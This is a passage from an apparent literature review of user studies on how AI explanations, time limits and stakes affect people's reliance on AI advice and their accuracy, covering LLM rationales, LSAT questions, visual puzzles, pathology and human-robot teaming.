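The averages hid two opposite effects. On beer reviews and logic questions, an explanation of the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, because they accepted more of its advice in both cases. Highlighting the words that supported each verdict, positive and negative, made people less willing to accept advice when the AI's confidence was low, but it did not make them more accurate, since someone who doubts the AI still has to work out the right answer.

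Book reviews were an exception. When the AI misjudged one, people who saw its reasons did about 5 percent better than people who saw only its confidence. Most of the reviews it misjudged were ones that people working alone had judged correctly. Participants learned after each review whether they had been right, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants became wary of the AI after seeing it make a few obvious mistakes.

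Few participants seem to have used the explanations to check the AI's reasoning. The researchers coded a sample of participants' accounts of how they had worked, and only 17 people, about 5 percent, described doing this. On the logic questions, the figure was 2 percent. More people used the highlights to skim the reviews faster. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, who proposed the verifiability theory three years later, worked on this study.

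### Written rationales and persuasion

Language models can generate arguments for their answers instead of only highlighting evidence. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more persuasive arguments do more harm. Half of the 320 online participants predicted whether a person in an old American census earned more than a certain income, and the other half predicted whether a secondary-school student would pass a course. Participants saw a table of facts about the person and a prediction by GPT-4o, which was right in roughly 72 to 76 percent of the income cases and 67 to 69 percent of the student cases. One group saw only this information. The others also saw a rationale that the researchers had told GPT-4o to write in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

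The researchers had registered the hypothesis that more persuasive rationales would raise reliance and lower accuracy. Accuracy did not differ detectably between the groups (p = 0.44). Reliance was significantly higher with neutral rationales than with the prediction alone, so a plain statement of reasons was enough to make people agree more. The increase fell just short of significance with persuasive rationales and tapered off with extremely persuasive ones, perhaps because the exaggerated language put people off.

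An exploratory analysis suggests why accuracy did not rise along with agreement. Participants who saw rationales followed more wrong advice, and this increase was at least as large as the increase in right advice they followed. They therefore seem to have got worse at telling right advice from wrong. However, the change in reliance was modest, and the experiment could have missed a small gain in accuracy.

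Extremely persuasive rationales also slowed people down considerably, even though the researchers started timing only once the whole text was on the screen. The extra time did not make people's answers more accurate, as the verifiability theory would predict when people cannot check the outcome from a table of facts.

GPT-4o was already dated when the study appeared, so the researchers gave the same prompts to newer models and compared the accuracy of the predictions and the style of the rationales. They concluded that new participants would probably behave much like the original ones. That is reasonable for these two tasks, where a better model cannot supply the missing facts, but it may not apply to tasks where a better model could write a better argument.

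*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) reports a similar trade-off. The more an explanation convinced people that an answer was correct, the worse they became at spotting wrong answers. Participants gave the lowest ratings to reasoning traces, the steps a model writes out before it answers, and called them helpful in only 56.5 percent of responses. They gave the highest ratings to explanations that the researchers generated separately, after the answer.

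When people found an explanation unhelpful, they trusted the answer less, and this helped them because most of those answers were wrong. Developers who revise every explanation until users like it may therefore remove one of the few signs users have that an answer may be wrong.

### Agreement between sources

The used-car experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* used a newer model, GPT-5.1. Its 240 participants, all with some experience of buying or evaluating used cars, looked at photographs, specifications and the asking price, and judged whether the price was reasonable or too high. Three car experts had determined the correct answers, and the researchers chose listings so that the AI was right about 75 percent of them.

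Rationales raised the share of right advice that people followed from 69.9 to 74.6 percent but did not help them override wrong advice. The gap between the shares of right and wrong advice they followed therefore widened only from about 10 to 12 percentage points. Even the most successful group got only 66.9 percent right, so its members would have done better by accepting every recommendation.

The experiment also tested a more unusual kind of explanation. GPT-5.1 had judged each car three times, once from the photographs, once from the specifications and once from both, and some participants saw all three verdicts. The researchers hoped that disagreement between the photographs and the specifications would warn people to look more closely. It had no effect. Agreement did change people's behaviour:

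| Photographs and specifications agree | Only the overall verdict shown | All three verdicts shown |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Wrong advice overridden | 37.5% | 25.0% |

The researchers set the AI to be right 75 percent of the time whether or not the two verdicts agreed, so agreement carried no information about any particular car. Participants could not have known this, and in everyday life two sources that agree are often more reliable than one. But both verdicts came from the same model, which could make the same mistake twice, so treating them as independent opinions overstates the evidence.

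### Visual puzzles and logic questions

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides the main evidence that the value of an explanation depends on the task. It reports two experiments with visual puzzles and one with LSAT logic questions. Each puzzle, taken from the RAVEN collection, shows a grid of shapes with one panel missing. The solver has to infer the rule behind the grid and pick the missing panel from eight options.

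In the first experiment, 27 master's students answered each puzzle three times: before seeing any AI advice, after seeing the AI's answer, and after seeing an explanation. They rated their confidence from 1 to 5 each time. The explanations were either rationales by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or heatmaps from DCNet, a network trained on such puzzles.

| | Before AI advice | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
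|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

The students became more accurate after seeing the AI's answer, but more confident only after seeing the explanation, which did not improve their accuracy further. A researcher who measured only confidence would have credited the explanation with the improvement. The three steps also isolate the explanation's effect, though students who had already answered a puzzle twice may have been reluctant to change their minds again.

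In the second experiment, 100 students, 20 in each condition, attempted ten hard puzzles each. The researchers chose puzzles so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four. Students working alone solved 24.6 percent. Those who saw the AI's answer, with or without a rationale, a heatmap or a list of probabilities, solved between 53.5 and 60.5 percent, and no form of support was significantly better than another.

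Students who saw Claude's rationales followed 84.2 percent of its right answers but corrected only 16.2 percent of its wrong ones, compared with 37.5 percent for those who saw probabilities. Across all the forms of support, the differences in correction rates were not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055). To correct an error, students had to reject the AI's answer and find the right one among the other seven options. People who solve a quarter of the puzzles without help will often fail to do that even when they distrust the AI, so a low correction rate is only partly a sign of overreliance.

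The third experiment used the same design with ten LSAT questions and 80 students, again 20 per condition. ChatGPT-5 supplied the answers, and the researchers selected six questions that it got right and four that it got wrong. Some students saw ChatGPT-5's rationale, and others saw the expert-written explanations from Bansal and colleagues' study.

| Logic questions: what students saw | Right advice followed | Wrong advice corrected | Accuracy |
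|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and expert-written explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and ChatGPT-5's rationale | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

ChatGPT-5's rationales raised the students' accuracy by 24 percentage points, to well above the AI's own 60 percent. About 16 of those points came from following correct advice more often and about 8 from correcting more of the AI's mistakes, as expected if the students were better at telling right advice from wrong. They still left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

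Each condition had only 20 people, but the difference in accuracy is large and highly significant (p < 0.001) against each of the other groups. The evidence on error correction is weaker because every group faced the same four wrong answers, and a different four might have given a different result. The correction rates of 47.5 and 27.5 percent represent 38 and 22 decisions out of 80. Cohen and colleagues also report exactly the same test statistic for error correction as for accuracy, which suggests that one of the two was copied by mistake.

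No group answered the logic questions without AI, so the experiment cannot show whether the students with rationales achieved complementarity.

### Two results on the same kind of question

Bansal and colleagues found that explanations of LSAT answers did not improve accuracy, with about 100 people per condition, while Cohen and colleagues found a large improvement with 20. The results conflict less than they seem to, because the large improvement in the second study came from ChatGPT-5's rationales. Expert-written explanations did only modestly better than the AI's answer alone in that study too (55.5 percent against 48.5).

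One possible reason is that a member of Bansal's team deliberately wrote the expert explanations of wrong answers to sound convincing. When ChatGPT-5 justifies its own wrong answer, an attentive reader may be able to find the faulty step in the text. Another possible reason is that the preparation-book explanations were very short, and two sentences may assert that an answer is right without giving the reader enough to check. There is little direct evidence for either possibility.

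The participants also differed. Bansal and colleagues used American crowd workers. Cohen and colleagues recruited science and engineering students through university mailing lists and paid them in Israeli shekels, so many were probably reading English as a second language. The researchers required adequate English but did not test it. For such readers, a clear rationale might help mainly by making the question easier to understand, which would be useful but would have little to do with catching the AI's mistakes.

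### Difficult decisions

In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) varied the difficulty of individual decisions within one task. Their 200 participants read short biographies and decided whether each person was a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. A simple classifier gave its answer first and was right on about 74 percent of the biographies. For 97 participants, the screen also highlighted the words that had counted most for and against that answer.

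The researchers measured difficulty by how much people disagreed when they had no AI advice:

difficulty = 1 − (share choosing the most popular answer − 0.2) ÷ 0.8

If people guessed randomly among the five professions, about 20 percent would choose each one, which corresponds to a difficulty of 1. If everyone chooses the same profession, the difficulty is 0, even if they are all wrong. The 14 biographies that the classifier got wrong ranged in difficulty from 0.10, where 92 percent of people chose the same answer, to 0.66, where 47 percent did.

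Participants accepted far more wrong advice on difficult biographies than on easy ones. Highlighted words made them less likely to accept it on easy biographies, but this benefit shrank as difficulty increased. On the hardest biographies the benefit disappeared, and the trend was towards more overreliance with explanations. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people can use such an explanation to catch a mistake only when they more or less know the answer already.

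The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence is fairly thin. The effect of explanations on agreement with wrong advice varied significantly with difficulty (p = 0.039), but their effect on accuracy did not (p = 0.118). The researchers also sorted the biographies into easy, medium and hard groups and measured how much more often people chose the wrong profession suggested by the AI when they had its advice than when they decided unaided. This increase did not differ significantly between participants with and without highlights in any group. The researchers had expected explanations to make no difference on easy decisions, so they developed their account of why explanations helped there after seeing the result. Even with explanations, people chose the wrong profession on easy biographies more often than people who had no AI.

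Explanations helped most on the hardest mazes, which looks like the opposite result, but mazes and biographies are hard for different reasons. A large maze is hard only because it takes a long time to solve, and a line drawn through a wall is wrong in a maze of any size. A hard biography takes no longer to read than an easy one, but it fits several professions. If someone treats patients, runs a laboratory and teaches students, highlighting "patients" gives a reason for "physician" without ruling out "professor". Much medical work resembles the biographies, as Zhang and colleagues note, because two scans can be equally complicated while the diagnosis is much less clear for one of them. Bansal and colleagues' exception also fits this account, since people found most of the AI's mistakes about book reviews easy to recognise.

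### Explaining the verdict or the uncertainty

Most explanations give reasons for the AI's answer, but some give reasons for its uncertainty instead. In *Show me the evidence*, 208 participants judged an AI's verdicts on eight claims from professional fact-checking websites. The AI was Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized open model, and the researchers chose claims so that half of its verdicts were wrong. One group saw an explanation of the verdict. Another saw an explanation of the uncertainty, which listed the passages that had made the model more or less certain, such as passages where two documents contradicted each other. A third group saw only the verdict and the model's certainty as a percentage. Everyone could open the two evidence documents with a click.

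In early trial sessions without a time limit, people mostly read the documents and paid little attention to the AI. The researchers therefore set a limit of five minutes per claim and asked participants to choose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research, instead of calling the claim true or false. The limit was generous, since people took 30 minutes on average for the whole session.

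| | Right advice used | Wrong advice used | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict and certainty only | 72.8% | 35.5% | 37 points |
| Explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 37 points |
| Explanation of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 39 points |

The researchers had hoped that explaining the uncertainty would reduce overreliance. Overreliance was slightly lower with these explanations, but the differences between groups were not significant. This may be partly because some participants found the explanations contradictory or confusing. One explanation, for a claim that windmills never repay the energy spent on building them, was that "expended to" in the evidence matched "invested in building" in the claim, which seems of little use to a reader.

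The gap between right and wrong advice is much wider here than in the used-car experiment. Access to the evidence may explain this, because a document can contradict the AI, which a photograph of a car rarely does. But the tasks also differ in other ways, and choosing to do more research is easier than declaring the AI wrong. Every group had the evidence, so the experiment cannot show how much it helped.

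The experiment does show that explanations replaced some of the checking. Of the participants who saw only the verdict and its certainty, 83 percent opened every document, compared with 57 percent of those who read an explanation of the verdict and 55 percent of those who read about the uncertainty. The participants who were given explanations read less without a measurable loss of discrimination. With longer documents, or an explanation that quoted its evidence selectively, skipping documents could lead to worse judgments.

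Explanations that contain something other than reasons for the AI's verdict may work better. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, asked 288 people to accept or reject eight loan applications with different kinds of explanation. Feature attribution did not improve accuracy, but counterfactual explanations did, although participants found them harder to understand. People who saw counterfactual explanations relied on the AI more when it was right, so at least part of the gain came from agreeing with the AI more often, as it did with the used cars.

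### Which features of the task matter

The contrast between puzzles and logic questions suggests that written rationales suit verbal tasks. Cognitive fit theory would predict this, and Cohen and colleagues similarly explain that students have to translate a sentence about shapes back into shapes. A verbal task is not sufficient, though, because participants in the biography experiment and those who saw the expert-written LSAT explanations were also working with text. A visual format was not sufficient for the puzzles either, because the heatmaps did no better than the rationales. The heatmaps showed where the network's answer was sensitive to the image, but not the rule.

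More of the results fit the idea that rationales help when people can check the reasoning. An attentive reader can answer an LSAT question from the text alone, and a rationale can point to the relevant words. When people judged whether a student had passed or what a stranger earned, they could not confirm the answer from what was on the screen, and rationales mostly increased their agreement with the AI. The visual puzzles don't fit this explanation as well, because anyone can count triangles to test a stated rule, yet the rationales did not help. Those rationales may have been poor. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved only 10 of the 16 puzzles in the first experiment, and for some of them the researchers had to tell it how many shapes there were. A newer model might write rationales that do help people with visual puzzles, in which case the difference between the LSAT and puzzle results would reflect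 the models' abilities rather than the tasks.

It is also unclear whether the students used the rationales for checking. They may have learned from them how the argument worked and then solved the question themselves. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) proposes measuring whether people can detect flawed reasoning and point to the step where it went wrong. This could distinguish the two uses, because students who had checked a mistaken rationale should be able to find its faulty step, while those who had only solved the question might not.

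A task can be hard because it is long or because it is ambiguous, and explanations can help much only with the first kind of difficulty. This distinction reconciles the results of the maze and biography experiments, but nobody has yet varied both kinds of difficulty in one experiment. The comparison of puzzles with logic questions also needs a better experiment, in which one model explains both tasks to the same people, the quality of its rationales is measured beforehand, and there are many more than four mistakes to find.

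## Experiments that add a time limit or raise the stakes

In most of the experiments so far, people could take as long as they liked, and their mistakes had little or no consequence for them. Emergency doctors have little time, and their mistakes can have serious consequences. According to the theories, people in a hurry will accept more of an AI's mistakes, either because checking uses up scarce time or because they start from the AI's answer and stop adjusting it too soon. Several experiments have tested this with a time limit, but of those described here, only Haduong and Smith's also varied the explanation.

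### Sick aliens and two timers

Siddharth Swaroop and colleagues ran two experiments for *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*. Online participants played a doctor who had to prescribe one medicine to each of a series of sick aliens. The screen listed each alien's symptoms and a set of rules that applied only to that alien. One alien had thirst, vomiting, bloating, a migraine and brain fog. Under its rules, brain fog led to low blood pressure, and an alien with a migraine, thirst, bloating and low blood pressure needed tranquillisers. Tranquillisers were the best choice because they accounted for four of the five symptoms. Vitamins were also correct but accounted for only three. Participants earned one point for the best medicine, half a point for a correct but inferior one, and nothing for a wrong one.

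The AI recommended the best medicine about 60 percent of the time, an inferior one 20 percent and a wrong one 20 percent, for an average score of 0.70. Its explanation named the intermediate symptom that led to the medicine, in this case low blood pressure. Participants could quickly confirm that the alien had low blood pressure, but they could not tell from this whether another medicine was better. Fok and Weld's imagined maze with three exits has the same problem.

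Some participants saw the AI's advice before answering, and others answered first and then saw it. A third group received a random mixture of these two formats and unaided puzzles, and a smaller group worked without AI throughout. Everyone who received advice also received the explanation, so the experiments test when to show explained advice but not whether explaining it was worthwhile.

Two timers created the time pressure. One counted down the whole shift, and the other gave a recommended 60 seconds for each alien. The second timer turned orange with 10 seconds left and red at zero, then counted into negative numbers, but people faced no consequences for going over. In the answer-first format, they had another 20 seconds to reconsider after seeing the advice.

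In the first experiment, 159 people worked four five-minute shifts, with timers in every other shift. Overreliance on advice-first recommendations was 51 percent without timers and 56 percent with them, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.13). The researchers noticed that people who had been through a timed shift kept working fast after the timers disappeared. They think hurried people learn a quick way of doing the task and keep to it, even if it makes them less accurate. If hospital staff do the same, a rush early in the evening could still affect their decisions once the department is quiet. But no participant worked four untimed shifts, so ordinary practice could account for some of the speed.

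The second experiment avoided the problem by giving each of 316 new participants a single 20-minute session, either with timers or without.

| | Score, no timers | Score, timers | Seconds per puzzle, no timers | Seconds per puzzle, timers | Overreliance, no timers | Overreliance, timers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.66 | 0.51 | 86 | 44 | – | – |
| Advice-first | 0.77 | 0.74 | 76 | 41 | 41% | 59% |
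| Answer-first | 0.79 | 0.76 | 79 | 55 | 36% | 44% |
| Mixture | 0.73 | 0.73 | 76 | 54 | 50% | 44% |

When people saw the AI's advice first, adding a timer raised overreliance from 41 to 59 percent (p = 0.008), and people spent just over half as long on each puzzle. Their scores hardly fell. Swaroop and colleagues counted an answer as overreliance if it matched the AI's and was wrong or inferior. The AI gave such answers in 40 percent of puzzles, so an increase of 18 percentage points affects only about 7 puzzles in 100, and people still earned half a point on some of these.

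The timers lowered scores much more for people without AI, whose average fell from 0.66 to 0.51. The advantage of advice-first help therefore grew from 0.11 to 0.23, even though people accepted more of the AI's mistakes. These figures are rough because only about 40 participants worked without AI. They still show why overreliance alone is a poor guide to whether AI helps under time pressure, since time pressure also worsens people's own judgement.

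### Speed against accuracy

With the timers on, participants took 14 seconds less per puzzle with advice-first than with answer-first, but scored 0.02 lower. Whether answer-first's extra accuracy is worth the time depends on how much harm a mistake does and how many patients are waiting. The table shows what each format would produce in an hour.

| | Advice-first | Answer-first |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles completed | 88 | 65 |
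| Points scored | 65 | 50 |
| Points missed | 23 | 16 |

A missed point represents one wrong medicine or two inferior ones. Suppose that the queue never ends and that a missed point does c times as much harm as a scored point does good. An hour of advice-first work is then worth 65 − 23c, and an hour of answer-first work is worth 50 − 16c. Answer-first is better only if c is more than 15 ÷ 7, or about 2.1. Above about 3.2, answer-first also does more harm than good, and it does less harm than advice-first only because it gets through fewer patients. It is therefore worth choosing only when c is between about 2.1 and 3.2, which is quite a narrow range.

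The calculation changes when the number of patients is fixed. For 100 aliens, answer-first would earn two more points but take 23 minutes longer. A clinic with time to spare might accept the delay, but an emergency department with a full waiting room probably would not.

The speed advantage was statistically significant (p = 0.02), but accuracy did not differ detectably between the three groups with advice (p = 0.45). If both formats truly score 0.75, answer-first is better only when a missed point subtracts more than three times what a scored point adds, and with that penalty the average puzzle loses more than it gains in either format. If the true gap is 0.06, which is also consistent with the data, the threshold is about 1.3 rather than 2.1.

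However, one format may not suit everyone. People who overrelied in the first half of the session tended to do so in the second half as well. Swaroop and colleagues split participants into two equal groups by how much they overrelied. The group that overrelied less achieved complementarity, but the other group generally did not. Personality questionnaires did not significantly predict which group a person would fall into, so a system would have to classify people by how they used its advice.

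On hard puzzles solved under time pressure, habitual overreliers in the mixture group scored 55 percent when they saw the advice first and 70 percent when they answered first. On easy puzzles, answering first only slowed them down. The other participants were about equally accurate on hard puzzles in both formats, but faster when they saw the advice first. A system might therefore ask habitual overreliers to answer first on hard cases and show everyone else the advice at once. This was an exploratory analysis of one group with only about two dozen habitual overreliers, so the rule needs its own trial before anyone relies on it.

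### Explanations under a 30-second limit

Haduong and Smith asked 302 crowd workers to judge hotel reviews in an answer-first experiment. One group saw only the classifier's label, another also saw highlighted words, and a third read a rationale of fewer than 50 words that ChatGPT wrote in January 2025. Each participant judged eight reviews under each of three conditions. In the baseline condition, every right answer earned 50 cents. In the payment condition, every wrong answer also cost 80 cents. In the timed condition, a right answer earned 50 cents only if it came within 30 seconds. Haduong and Smith chose the reviews so that half the advice was wrong, although the classifier was right about 86 percent of the time in testing.

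In the baseline condition, people who read rationales corrected more of their own mistakes and kept more of their right answers than people who saw only the label, so their relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance were both higher. The time limit cancelled this benefit. Both ratios fell significantly in the rationale group (p < 0.01 for each) and also fell among people who saw highlighted words. Among people who saw only the label, relative self-reliance fell, but relative AI reliance hardly changed.

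This is the most direct evidence that a deadline can remove the benefit of an explanation. It is consistent with the cost-benefit account, in which people under pressure give up long explanations first. Participants also hurried more than they needed to. With a 30-second limit, they took only about 20 seconds per review, compared with about 30 in the other two conditions.

Haduong and Smith think that hurried participants relied heavily on the AI. One participant wrote about the timed reviews, "I ended up relying on the AI's decision and just went with it." Heavy reliance cannot fully explain the results, because people who simply follow the AI correct more of their own mistakes, which should have raised relative AI reliance. Both ratios fell in the rationale group, so hurry seems to have made people worse at telling right advice from wrong. Some may have followed the AI while others stopped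 paying attention to it.

Two other results are harder to explain. First, it is not obvious why ChatGPT's rationales helped people distinguish right labels from wrong ones, since ChatGPT could have justified either label. Perhaps its arguments for wrong labels were weaker, but the experiment did not test this. Second, highlighted words lowered relative AI reliance in the baseline condition, whereas Schemmer and colleagues had found an increase. The two experiments used the same kind of reviews, the same highlighting technique, and similar interfaces and participants. Because such similar experiments disagree about an explanation's effect without a deadline, a single result about its effect under a deadline needs repeating.

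### Pathologists with ten seconds

In the experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first on their own and then, two weeks later, with an AI. In both rounds, they had a 10-second countdown for half of the images. The AI was a purpose-built detection network that was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the others. Its estimates came with explanations, which were example images and an overlay marking the cells it had detected. No expert saw an estimate without them, so this experiment also could not measure what the explanations contributed.

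The countdown increased the weight that experts gave to the AI's estimate from 0.48 to 0.54 (p = 0.017). This version of the weight of advice measures how far an estimate moved, but not whether it moved towards the AI. Experts who judge the same image twice, two weeks apart, often give different answers anyway, and no group repeated the task without AI to measure that variation. In a regression that takes direction into account, the weight on the AI's estimate also rose, from 0.41 to 0.48. Experts with more years of experience gave the AI less weight.

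*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), a companion paper about confirmation bias, reports a similar increase, from 0.49 to 0.55. It appears to use the same 560 estimates, so it is not independent support. It also reports that the experts were almost as confident with the countdown (3.63 out of 5) as without it (3.65), so their confidence did not reflect their greater reliance on the AI.

The extra weight experts gave the AI did not lead them to reverse more correct judgements. Direct DNA sequencing requires a sample with at least 25 percent tumour cells, so the researchers counted the cases in which an expert's first estimate was on the right side of this threshold and the expert then changed to the wrong side, where the AI's estimate was. There were 19 such cases among 280 estimates with the countdown and 19 among 280 without it (about 7 percent each). The average error in these cases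 was larger with the countdown (28 percentage points against 19), but with so few cases and errors that varied so much, chance could easily produce that difference.

Over both conditions, 38 estimates crossed the threshold in the wrong direction along with the AI, and 29 crossed it in the right direction. The AI still reduced the mean error, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. The benefit looks greater under time pressure, as it did in the experiment with the aliens, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.46).

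### How long explanations take to read

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, measured how much time explanations take when there is no deadline. Their 283 online participants predicted whether university students in Portugal would graduate or drop out, saw advice from an AI that was right 73 percent of the time, and then made a final choice. Some saw only the advice, while the others also saw how much each fact about the student had counted toward the advice, shown as highlighting in the data table, a bar chart or text.

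People spent 1.9 times as long on the final choice with highlighting as with advice alone, 3.2 times as long with the bar chart and 4.0 times as long with the text. If the choice takes 4 seconds with advice alone, highlighting adds 3 or 4 seconds and text adds 12. These added times are close to the 3 and 12 seconds used in the earlier reading-time calculation.

The text took longest to read, although it contained the same information as the highlighting. It was also the most persuasive. When the AI disagreed with a participant's first choice, the odds of switching to the AI's answer were 6.5 times as high with text as with advice alone, and 4.9 times as high with the bar chart. Both estimates are very uncertain, with a range of about 2 to 22 for text. The researchers added the text and the bar chart in a second round that used a different AI model, so the groups differed in more than format.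 Among participants with no experience of AI, those who saw the text switched in 77 percent of cases when the AI was right and 73 percent when it was wrong, so the extra reading time hardly helped them tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

Most participants did not read everything. The researchers hid an instruction to choose the incorrect option inside one explanation, and 87 percent of those who encountered it did not follow it. This was an easy case in which the AI agreed with everyone's first choice. Overall, people spent only about half as long on the final choice when the AI agreed with them. They were already reading mainly when the AI disagreed, so a deadline would mainly reduce the time they spend on cases where an explanation could change the outcome.

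### Why results on time pressure conflict

Time pressure has increased reliance on AI in some experiments and reduced it in others. Results from older research on automation are also mixed. Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which people relied more on an automated aid when time was short and another in which they relied on it less. They also cite a study of price judgements in which time pressure had no effect on anchoring.

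Much of the disagreement probably comes from whether people see the AI's advice before or after giving their own answer. Accepting the advice is the quickest option when it arrives with the case, but people who have already answered can finish faster by keeping their answer. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, studied the two stages of an answer-first decision separately. Shortening the time to study the case before the first answer had effects on reliance that depended on the task, while shortening the time for the final decision usually made people follow the AI less. Participants mostly kept their initial answers and needed time to be persuaded to change them.

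| Experiment | When people saw the advice | Effect of less time |
|---|---|---|
| Rastogi and colleagues | With the case | Rejected wrong advice less often (48% against 67%) |
| Swaroop and colleagues, advice-first | With the case | Overreliance rose from 41% to 59% |
| Rosbach and colleagues | With the case, two weeks after their own estimate | Weight on the AI rose from 0.48 to 0.54 |
| Swaroop and colleagues, answer-first | After their own answer | Overreliance rose slightly, from 36% to 44% |
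| Cao and colleagues, final decision hurried | After their own answer | Usually followed advice less |
| Haduong and Smith, with rationales | After their own answer | Corrected fewer mistakes and kept fewer right answers |

In all three experiments that showed the AI's advice together with the case, people relied more on the AI when they were short of time. The results are weaker and more mixed when people answered before seeing the advice, which would be expected if time pressure leads people to do whatever takes no further thought. The hotel-review results fit this explanation only partly, because people under time pressure corrected fewer of their own mistakes, as they would if they were sticking to their first answers, but also abandoned more correct answers.

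The design of an experiment can also hide an effect. Overreliance with and without timers differed by 5 percentage points in the first alien experiment, where the same people worked under both conditions, and by 18 in the second, where different people worked under each. Haduong and Smith's participants and the pathologists also worked both with and without a limit. If their hurried habits carried over to the untimed work, those experiments may understate the effect of time pressure on people who work only under a limit.

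A time limit also means different things in different experiments. The timers in the alien experiment only showed a recommended pace, but they nearly halved the time people took. People given 30 seconds for a hotel review rushed, even though that was as long as they normally needed. In an emergency department, pressure comes from the number of patients and the condition of each one. A countdown on a screen imitates this poorly, a limitation Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge in their own experiment.

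Order and time also interact over longer periods. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) asked 393 people to read seven documents about a town's contaminated water and write an essay on whether the town should accept the polluting company's offer. Participants had 10 or 30 minutes. They could use a GPT-4o chatbot for the first third of that time, the last third, all of it or none of it. The experiment also bears on whether people should think before they consult the AI, although it tested access to a chatbot and not advice with an explanation.

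| Average essay score | Chatbot in first third | Chatbot throughout | Chatbot in last third | No chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 3.8 | 3.5 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| 30 minutes | 4.5 | 4.7 | 5.8 | 5.8 |

With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start wrote significantly better essays than those who got it at the end, but not significantly better ones than those who never had it. With 30 minutes, the groups that started without the chatbot scored higher than those that started with it. None of these 30-minute differences was significant individually, but the overall change in pattern between the two time limits was (p < 0.001). People who started with the chatbot gained little from the extra 20 minutes. With 30 minutes, those who had it throughout also remembered less of the documents than those who never had it.

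Asking people to think first can therefore leave them too little time to use the AI when the deadline is short. With 10 minutes, the late group had just over three minutes left when the chatbot appeared, and 38 percent of them said they could not use it effectively. A doctor who has to commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice may likewise have no time left to consider it.

### Higher stakes

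A larger bonus reduced overreliance in the maze experiments, but in other experiments higher stakes have mostly made people slower. When Haduong and Smith took away 80 cents for each wrong answer, participants spent 40 percent longer on their first judgement and 10 percent longer considering the advice, but their overall performance hardly changed. Participants who saw highlighted words corrected more of their own mistakes than they had in the baseline condition, while those who read rationales corrected fewer and also gave up more right answers.

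Johnson (2026), in *Raising the Stakes*, found that higher stakes increased overreliance. Fifty-two people diagnosed an invented bone disease from X-rays of creatures made of blocks, first alone and then with advice from an image classifier that was right about 28 of the 40 cases. They received no explanations. Johnson told 28 participants that the disease was life-threatening and that they could earn a £4.50 bonus, and told the other 24 that the disease was mild and that they could earn £1.50. With AI advice, the high-stakes group took longer over each diagnosis than the low-stakes group and gave more wrong answers when the AI was wrong, but they were no more or less accurate overall.

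Johnson also examined whether taking longer helped people keep a right answer when the AI contradicted it. In the low-stakes group it did. An increase of one standard deviation in decision time multiplied the odds of keeping a right answer by 3.09. Johnson concludes that in the high-stakes group, people deferred more to wrong advice the longer they deliberated, but judging by the figures, taking longer seems to have made no difference in that group. The adjustment for high stakes multiplied the 3.09 by 0.32, giving about 1.

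The stakes may not have felt different to the two groups, because the median participant in each gave the diagnosis the highest possible rating for importance. If they did feel different, the verifiability theory could explain why the results differed from those with the mazes. People who wanted the larger bonus in the maze task could check the AI's route, whereas Johnson's participants could only look at the same ambiguous X-ray for longer. Johnson suggests that uncertain people under pressure may have preferred to let the AI decide.

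### AI that acts alongside a person

In all these experiments, the AI gave advice and waited for a decision. In a fast-moving task, an AI teammate acts at the same time as the person, who has no recommendation to accept or reject. Explanations then show what the AI is doing and will probably do next, so that the person can plan around it. The person has to read them while doing part of the work.

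Researchers have long tried to specify what an AI teammate should display. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a review of 133 studies, mentions a three-layer framework for transparency by Chen and colleagues. Another common scheme divides a person's awareness of a situation into perceiving what is happening, understanding it and predicting what comes next.

Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022), in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, used the second scheme to study people working with a simulated robot in Minecraft. Each team had to build a house from 89 objects as quickly as possible. The robot could collect materials and make some of the parts, but only the human could build. They could not talk to each other, but the human could see the game from the robot's point of view.

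The robot used two small decision trees. One inferred what the human was doing, and the other used that inference to choose the robot's action. In one condition, the screen showed both trees in full and highlighted the branches in use. In another, it showed only a short phrase for each tree's current result. In a third, it showed no explanation.

In the first experiment, 48 people watched about 10 minutes of play in each condition and answered questions every two minutes. Explanations improved their awareness at the higher levels, which concern how the robot makes decisions and what it will do next. Explanations did not improve their perception of what was happening, which they could already see from the two views of the game.

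In the second experiment, people played with the robot themselves, and better awareness did not always improve team performance. Novices performed better with explanations, although the more detailed kind could overload them. Experts performed worse with explanations than without them. Paleja and colleagues conclude that attending to the explanations hurt experts' performance more than understanding the robot better helped it.

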